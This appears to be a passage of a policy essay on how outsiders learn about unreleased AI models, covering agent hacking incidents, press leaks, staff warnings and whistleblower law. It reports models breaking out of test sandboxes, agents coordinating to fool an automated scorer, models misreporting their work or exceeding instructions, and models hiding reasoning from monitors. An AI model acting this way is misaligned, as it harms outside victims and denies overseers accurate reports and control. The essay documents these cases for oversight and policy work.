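The attack also showed that the models' skills worked outside a test. Hacking benchmarks usually use invented targets, so a sceptic could doubt that a high score means much against a real company's defences. OpenAI concluded that the abilities it measured in tests "do apply in real-world settings". Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, published its own technical account, so this is one of the few claims about an unreleased model that an outside party has confirmed from its own records.

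A benchmark score for a single agent also would not have predicted how many agents would work together. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI's first account had described models fixated on finding the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. That goal is more worrying, and the public might not have heard of it if OpenAI had investigated alone.

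### How incidents mislead

OpenAI had set up the models in these cases differently from its products. It had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests, switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and in some cases let them reason far longer than its products allow. Most of the models had instructions to break into something. People who took the attack as a sign of what ChatGPT might do to them would have overestimated the danger from the product, though not necessarily from the internal model.

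The incidents also involved very different levels of skill, despite similar headlines. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack used state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. Anthropic's models used only basic techniques against poorly protected systems, and had been told that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. An OpenAI executive described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated". Neither the Anthropic case nor the Medicare breach is good evidence that an internal model was far ahead of the best public models.

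Irregular, an outside firm that runs hacking tests, was involved in the Google and Anthropic cases and in similar ones at OpenAI and Meta. It told The Business Times that the breaches were all part of the same issue (*Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). The models had internet access that they were not supposed to have. Because the cases share a cause, they don't show that four developers independently lost control of their models, and they reveal more about one testing arrangement than about the models themselves.

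The breaches were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, about one in 23,500. Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not public. The two figures are compatible because they count different things. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in tests it could not complete any other way. Two million such runs would produce 30,000 attempts, possibly without a breach.

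A lack of reported incidents is not reassuring, because victims may not notice them. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without the email. Even perfect detection would reveal only abilities that harm someone outside the company, so it would miss a model that had become excellent at designing its successor.

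Finally, a company that investigates itself decides what to examine and how to classify what it finds. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded both earlier alarms. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report, which did cover those alarms, left out the instructions the company had given the agents. Outsiders need those instructions to judge how much of the behaviour was unprompted. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted with US government websites in ways it had not anticipated, but it did not consider any of this a breach.

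Outside investigators also have reason to be tactful. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators depend on access that AI companies grant voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

### Which cases the deadlines would have caught

SB 53 probably did not require anyone to report any of the four cases. State officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The other three were less serious. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline does not apply until January.

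Even if the laws had covered all four incidents and required companies to tell the victims, which California's does not, the deadlines would have made a clear difference only to Medicare. California's 15 days would have run out by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it understood what had happened. Anthropic found its breaches on a Friday and sent notices the following Monday, which would roughly have met New York's deadline but missed the 48-hour deadline that California's expert panel has proposed. Google's case is impossible to assess without the date it told the victims.

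By mid-September, OpenAI was promising to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the longer limit would have expired on 28 August, almost four weeks before Australians heard about the Medicare incident. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready and how much investigation it needs.

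These deadlines start at discovery, so a 15-day rule would have cut the 83 days before OpenAI's email only to between 58 and 69. Faster detection would have shortened the delay more, and OpenAI's detection has improved. On 20 September, an internal research model contacted an outside chatbot it was not supposed to reach. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. When agents entered a New South Wales state system soon afterwards, OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours, Kwon said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

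### Whether officials changed their minds

Australia's inquiry produced the most public information. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised and conceded that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. That count could rise, because OpenAI was reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). In November, the government released the emails and texts after a senator's request, and they showed that the government had delayed too.

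The government set up a taskforce and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI supports. The case for AI safety legislation in 2027 also grew stronger. None of this required officials to judge how capable OpenAI's internal models were. The hearing established that an unreleased model can harm people who have never used it, and that its owner may take months to tell them.

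The incidents clearly prompted one American inquiry but may not have prompted another. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry at the end of the month, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Both inquiries could obtain records that a company would not volunteer, but the public will benefit only if the investigators publish their findings or take the company to court, as California has.

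Statements by politicians who were already worried about AI are weak evidence of a change of mind. On 4 September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois AI laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They asked AI companies to negotiate a common pace of development because they expected progress to move faster than government. That request went further than their own laws, but they already believed AI could be dangerous before the Hugging Face incident. President Trump, who was less convinced of the danger, rejected limits on AI development about a week later.

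METR disputed the view that danger begins with a product launch in January 2025, but the incidents did the most to change it. By November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues had described once-hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns", and an Anthropic spokesperson had told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Officials have much less reason to think they now know how far internal models have advanced. The Hugging Face attack gave them a single observation of a prototype that OpenAI has since switched off. Mandatory incident reports would reveal more models, but only those that misbehave and get caught. A company with a far stronger model that never entered anyone else's systems would have nothing to report.

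## Press leaks about unreleased models

The public can learn about an unreleased model that never attacks anyone if somebody talks about it or leaves a file unprotected. Reporters broke the news of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra before the companies announced either model. The reliability of such a story depends on how the information got out.

An accidental exposure happens when a company fails to protect its own documents, which are probably genuine but may be drafts or sales copy. An anonymous source is someone whose name the reporter knows but withholds, so readers can't judge how much that person saw first-hand. A planted story comes from someone serving the company's interests, usually with its permission. It tends to be accurate about facts the company will later confirm and selective about everything else.

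Outsiders can also infer a hidden model from what a company leaves unsaid. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a system card in which OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. The phrase may mean that an internal model reached that level earlier, or it may just be careful drafting.

### Q* and the road to o1

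In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back within days. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some staff thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. One source said it could solve certain mathematical problems, though only at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claimed mathematical ability. Another unnamed person then told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter.

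A week later, Altman told The Verge that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak". His calling it a leak suggested that Q* was real, but not that it was dangerous.

OpenAI released a preview of o1, a new reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. The leak was therefore right about the direction of OpenAI's research. But the link between Q* and o1 comes mainly from press reports, including a July 2024 Reuters report that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry.

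The alarming part of the story held up less well. The law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI paid for the review and published only a summary, but no better evidence has emerged for the original account. Readers who believed the 2023 reports would have overestimated the immediate danger. They might also have underestimated the method, since it was hard to predict from grade-school mathematics what o1 would do ten months later.

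### Reports that were wrong

In October 2024, The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch its next frontier model, Orion, by December, and that an executive had suggested it could be up to 100 times more powerful than GPT-4. Altman replied, "fake news out of control". OpenAI did not launch such a model that year, but in February 2025 Altman said Orion was the internal name for GPT-4.5, which the company released later that month.

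The leaked launch date was wrong, or OpenAI changed its plans. The claim about the model's power was too vague to test, but GPT-4.5 scored far below OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o3-mini in competition mathematics. A company can truthfully deny one detail of a leak and still lead readers to doubt all of it, and anyone who took Altman's reply to mean that Orion did not exist was also wrong.

Some false reports have no insider behind them. In June 2026, a web page in the style of a news story announced that OpenAI had released GPT-6, with better reasoning, coding and scientific problem-solving, which almost any launch announcement would mention. OpenAI actually launched the model on 3 September, when it first offered GPT-6 Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

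### How Anthropic exposed Mythos

Anthropic revealed its unreleased model Mythos by mistake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explains that the software Anthropic used to manage its website made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed the setting. Anyone who knew how to request them could access close to 3,000 unpublished files without a login, including a draft blog post announcing the model.

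Fortune could check this leak much more thoroughly than it could an anonymous remark. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, had each found the material, and Fortune asked Pauwels to assess it. When Fortune contacted Anthropic on 26 March 2026, the company closed access to the files and confirmed that it was testing a new model. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the model "the most capable we've built to date".

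The leak is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because the other files included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also accidentally published the source code of Claude Code five days later. Anthropic is unlikely to have given competitors the code for its most popular coding tool on purpose.

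The draft was genuine, but Anthropic had written it to launch a product. Anthropic claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6, then its best released model, but the passages that Fortune published contained no numbers. Anthropic also described the model as far ahead of all others at hacking. If it had that lead in March, it no longer did four weeks after the leak, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did about as well in the first results from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack.

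The draft was right about the plan to let defenders use the model first, but less reliable on the model's name. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the post that differed only in the name, "Mythos" in one and "Capybara" in the other. Even a genuine document can include details that the company has not settled.

The public learned of Mythos through a leak, 30 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version and 12 days before the company published its system card. The leak shortened the period of secrecy by more than a quarter, but it revealed little about what the model could do, and officials still had to wait for the card to see test results.

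### The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

The quick confirmation is less impressive because the Journal's story already quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The story looks more like an authorised disclosure than a leak, though the newspaper may have heard of the decision elsewhere and then asked for an interview. Either way, OpenAI was able to explain the decision in its own words.

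Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify. It was less accurate in reporting what it had done and more willing to go beyond its instructions. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Outsiders could not check these claims, so OpenAI's confirmation is weak evidence of how badly the model behaved, though it is good evidence that the company made the decision.

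Headlines that OpenAI had "scrapped" or "abandoned" the model also made the decision sound more final than it was. OpenAI said it would keep refining the underlying model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the Journal's story. In a document of 18 November, OpenAI described the decision as a postponement that gave it more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame. The problem may not be fully solved. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

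### The Axios report of November 2026

The broadest leak so far came on 24 November. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and heard that both companies had unreleased models far stronger than their products. Many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

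The sources said that the models were hard, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic had already delayed pretraining one recent model to improve security. In the quoted replies, neither spokesperson disputed that the companies have much stronger models, but their silence does not confirm it.

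| Claim | What the companies have published or admitted | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Both have far stronger unreleased models | Both credit mathematical results to unreleased models, and OpenAI has published a better log-perplexity score for one | Stronger models exist; nobody outside has measured how much stronger |
| Internal models hide their reasoning | OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which is on sale, evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests | Plausible, but the published finding is about a released model |
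| Internal models are hard to control | OpenAI told California of more than 80 losses of control in testing | Supported for OpenAI; less public evidence for Anthropic |
| Many staff think release would be unsafe | Neither company has said how many | Unconfirmed |
| Staff are debating whether to stop releases or training | Neither company has announced such a decision | Unconfirmed, though the caution both describe fits it |

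Most of the confirmation in the table came before the Axios report. Two days before the report, Pachocki had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. His call suggests OpenAI's leaders share some of the worry, but it doesn't show whether any of the specific claims are true. Neither company had stopped releasing models altogether. Exame notes that OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before the Axios report.

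OpenAI's outside assessors may provide a better check. Apollo Research will have access to some unreleased models and will study whether they could secretly work against their developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has promised public reports, though the arrangement does not cover Anthropic. If Apollo publishes examples of hidden reasoning in an unreleased model, readers will no longer have to rely on unnamed staff for that claim.

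Some Democrats in Congress reacted at once. Representative Greg Casar said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Casar's request was sensible, because sworn testimony would let legislators ask what each person had seen. Neither statement shows that either legislator had learned anything new about what the models can do.

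### Why leaks tend to exaggerate

People who leak information about unreleased models can exaggerate in the same way for very different reasons. An employee who wants AI development to slow and an executive raising money both have a reason to overstate how powerful an internal model is, whether to alarm people or to impress investors. A reader who hears both may think that opponents agree about the model, even though each would gain from overstating its abilities.

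Some sources speak against their own interests. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price in early trading on the day of the Axios report. The fall may have had other causes, but employees who own shares risk losing money when they raise an alarm. That risk makes them less likely to invent claims, though not less likely to make honest mistakes.

Dramatic versions of a leak also spread the most widely. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* puts the most extreme position in its headline, although the article reports that other employees think the problems are fixable. Someone who reads only the headline would think the staff of both companies had called for a halt.

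Leaks rarely include test results, so readers can't use them to estimate how far an unreleased model is ahead of public ones. Someone impressed by a new model might call it "far more powerful" whether its lead is within a benchmark's margin of error or as large as GPT-4's over GPT-3.5.

Competitors are better placed to tell good rumours from bad. Some AI companies track gossip about their rivals well, and Buck and Anders often hear about one company from friends at another. A researcher who knows a source can ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with other accounts. Even so, specialists can misjudge what others know. Buck and Anders heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about the training method behind its reasoning models. They also expect gossip to dry up if AI progress becomes very rapid, when outsiders would need it most.

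### How far a report should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has an unreleased model able to do a week of skilled work on its own. The reader then sees a press report in which one anonymous source says the company has such a model. Bayes' rule updates the 20% based on how likely such a report would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

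In this example with invented numbers, a report like this would appear 30% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, because sources exaggerate and misunderstand. The report is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the reader's original odds from 1 to 4 (20%) to 3 to 4 (43%). The claim is still more likely to be false than true. If the drama of the story doubles the chance of a false report to 20%, the probability should rise only to 27%.

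Two dozen sources may be much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because colleagues may have watched the same demonstration or read the same excited message. If the sources were independent and each tripled the odds that the report was true, together they would multiply those odds by about 280 billion. Some Anthropic staff overrated Mythos Preview's research, and a reporter who had interviewed only them would have heard several sources agree on a mistake.

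Suppose instead that two dozen colleagues would have a 30% chance of telling a reporter the claim if it were true, and a 3% chance of repeating it through a shared mistake if it were false. Their combined reports then multiply the odds that the claim is true by ten.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company declines to comment | 90% | 80% | 22% |
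| One anonymous source | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| Two dozen colleagues who may share a mistake | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| An outside evaluator publishes a test that supports it | 50% | 1% | 93% |

Reports from another twenty colleagues would add little, because the same mistake could have misled them too. Even if the reports were certain to appear when the claim was true, the 3% chance of a shared mistake would keep the reader's confidence in the claim below 90%. A single source who had seen different evidence, such as a customer testing the model, could add more than all twenty colleagues.

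Axios's report covers two companies, and some of the people who described the debates were outsiders, so its sources were not all colleagues. But staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can't provide much first-hand evidence about each other's models. Axios doesn't say how many sources it had for each company, so readers can't tell how many people support each claim.

The claim that "many" employees think the models are unsafe to release needs different evidence. People are unlikely to be wrong about their own opinions, so the main risk is that the reporter heard mostly from worried employees. If the two companies had 10,000 employees in total and only 2% were that worried, there would still be 200 worried employees to interview. Two dozen interviews can show that serious disagreement exists, but only a confidential survey of a random sample of staff could show how common it is.

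## Departing employees and whistleblowers

When an employee speaks under their own name, readers can check what job the person did and what they stood to gain or lose, which they can't do with an anonymous source. But named employees have told the public much more about what people inside AI companies fear than about what unreleased models can do. This is partly because the law leaves staff freer to share opinions than test scores.

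### What an employee may say

Staff at AI companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement. Even without a contract, trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unreleased model's design almost certainly qualifies, and its test results probably do. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism reveals no secrets.

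Equity makes these promises expensive to break. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that "vest", meaning that employees earn them over time. If a company can cancel those shares, it can put financial pressure even on people who have left.

Whistleblower laws override some of employees' promises to stay silent, but most of these laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. Similarly, federal trade-secret law lets a person give a trade secret to a government official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Training a model that could do most of an accountant's job is legal, so an employee who told a senator about such a model would have no violation to report.

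In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe the remaining protections as patchy. One federal law protects warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but it covers only government employees. They write that state laws usually require a report to concern a violation of law, and they name New York as the exception.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter

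Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, which was pay he had already earned. OpenAI dropped its threat to take back the equity after the press covered the terms.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower law didn't help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted companies to provide an anonymous way to report dangers to directors, regulators and outside experts, and to let staff speak publicly until one existed.

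The public learned from the letter that a small group of insiders thought the dangers serious enough to risk their careers, but it learned nothing about what any unreleased model could do. The most useful revelation was about OpenAI's exit agreements, because it meant that people who had left without criticising the company might have had no complaints or might have signed an agreement not to criticise it.

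Kokotajlo probably did more to change people's expectations of AI progress afterwards as head of the AI Futures Project. Its scenario *AI 2027* made a forecast that anyone could compare with events, and it didn't rely on leaked test results.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that drew more than 125 million views. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

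Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have started to vest after six. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, so general excitement about AI could benefit him, although the temporary pause he suggested would more likely reduce the value of that equity.

He revealed little about capability and gave no score or date for any unreleased model. His most informative remark was that today's models "know when they're being tested", which he described as a daily fact of working with them, but AI companies had already published examples of this behaviour.

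Some of what alarmed Coxon was also public. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shocked him days before he resigned, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times. He worked at Anthropic, so he learned about OpenAI's agents from the public report.

Coxon's post was better evidence of attitudes. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One person can't speak for thousands of colleagues, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger presumably meant a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. His reply is strong support because he still worked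 at Anthropic and was in a position to know.

Coxon was milder about safety practice in his interview than in his post. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he feared that it would cut corners later under pressure to race. People who saw only the post could easily have thought that he had witnessed specific failures.

Three days after the interview, Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development, and Altman agreed. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that criticism from staff works partly because companies fear losing the people they need. That fear may have influenced Amodei and Altman, but the Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter that summer had already put pressure on both their companies.

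### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The next dispute began on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported, based on a leak, that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Reasoning models usually write out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and OpenAI's staff had read these records to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Pachocki called the story "confused" and also worried publicly that it could start a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

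OpenAI then looked for the source of the leak. Its security team questioned several employees, including the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October, in separate meetings at the same hour.

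The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. The table combines their accounts from Hindustan Times, Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and Koch's commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with an outside party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR about the Hugging Face attack was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice |
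| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it, having asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier |

OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". It added on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It did not say what the breach was. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason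 for the dismissals. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, points out that two days earlier OpenAI had signed the White House accord, which promised an outside auditor. Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings took place at the same time.

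That inference is shaky, because an employer that searched three people's records for one leak might well find a different problem with each and dismiss them together. The researchers' public posts also give OpenAI's denial some support. On 10 September, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later, Korbak said he was very happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with OpenAI, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI evidently tolerated a good deal of criticism, but it has published no evidence of the breach, so outsiders can't rule out either account. The word "whistleblower" is awkward in any case, because the three say they disclosed nothing confidential.

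In a similar dispute, which remains unresolved, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The public learned almost nothing from the 2026 dismissals about how strong OpenAI's internal models were. The reporting did include one clue about future models: staff at AI companies had spent the summer discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps.

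It was more informative about safety practice. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate the attack, while a senior executive wanted to keep METR from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Anthropic's agreement to give METR "employee-like access" also excludes model architectures. This keeps outside evaluators from seeing what the three researchers worried about most, which was new architectures that would make models harder to monitor.

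The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to exclude outside evaluators, but the company went ahead with its embedded assessments in November. The assessors still need staff to talk to them, but Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to, and Wang worried that employees would not "tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

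### What the two laws protect

California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees since January 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the US Senate, would protect many more. The table compares the bill with the relevant section of California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, and with SB 53's definition of a covered employee.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
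|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI |
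| To whom | The Attorney General, federal authorities, supervisors, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to act |
| Press and public | No | No |
| Status | In force | Pending |

Both protect an employee whose belief was reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. SB 53 also bars companies from using contracts to prevent these disclosures, and an employee who successfully sues over retaliation can recover attorney's fees. According to *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and summarise reports for officers and directors every quarter. The "Right to Warn" letter proposed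 an anonymous channel that would also reach regulators and outside experts.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The definition of eligibility is so narrow that Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might have had no protection even if he had taken his concerns to the Attorney General instead of X.

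SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee matters less when a company breaks the law. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, including a violation of SB 53, to a government agency. A programmer outside the definition could therefore still report that a company had lied to the state about catastrophic risk. Employees outside the definition have the least protection when they report dangers that break no law, which are the ones the signatories of the 2024 letter feared.

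The federal bill has stronger remedies. An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the company to a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary made no decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the financial regulator's programme for people who report securities fraud.

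The bill also bars retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which should prevent a company from cancelling a former employee's shares because they spoke to Congress. But it would not have resolved Kokotajlo's case, because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, and the bill protects only disclosures to officials and within the company.

Senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The original bill was still pending on 5 November.

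House members are considering a larger AI package that would replace state frontier safety laws with federal ones, which could affect California's SB 53. The original draft included whistleblower protections, but its authors have since split it into separate bills. Rep. Jay Obernolte said in September that these could be combined for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress could also pass the federal safety rules without the whistleblower protections, and employees in California might then lose some of what SB 53 gives them.

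### An engineer with nothing illegal to report

Suppose an engineer at a large California company maintains the software that trains its models. She knows that an internal model can do a week of skilled work on its own, while officials drafting an AI law think the best models can do only a day's work. She wants to tell a senator what the model can do, though she knows of no broken rule, security lapse or unsafe use.

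SB 53 wouldn't protect an employee who discloses how strong her company's internal model is if her job doesn't involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Even a colleague who did that work would have to show a danger, not just a strong model. The federal bill would cover her as an employee but probably not her disclosure, because a model's strength isn't a "specific" danger and the company hasn't failed to respond to one. Her lawyer could argue that keeping officials uninformed is such a failure, but she would be risking her job on an untested argument.

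One more fact could change the answer.

| What else she knows | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No protection | Probably none |
| The model can shut down power stations, and nobody monitors it | Protection only if her job involves such risks | Probably protected |
| The company told California the risk was low although its own tests showed otherwise | Protection if her job involves such risks; otherwise the state's general law should apply | Protection only if the danger is substantial and specific, or federal law was also broken |
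| A thief could easily copy the model's weights | Protection only if her job involves such risks and the theft could cause a catastrophe, or the company broke its published framework | Protected |

The third case would be rare, because companies file their summaries confidentially and an engineer is unlikely to have read them. In the last case, oddly, she could safely report weak security around the model, and could presumably explain how strong the model is to show why the security matters, but she could not safely report the model's strength alone.

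Lawmakers could protect employees who report a hidden model without rewriting either law's definition of danger. They could require companies to tell the government what their internal models can do, as the America First Policy Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation have proposed in different forms. A company that hid a much stronger model would then be breaking the law, and California's general statute would protect an employee who reported the violation. The federal bill would too, if the duty were federal.

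### The case against wider protection

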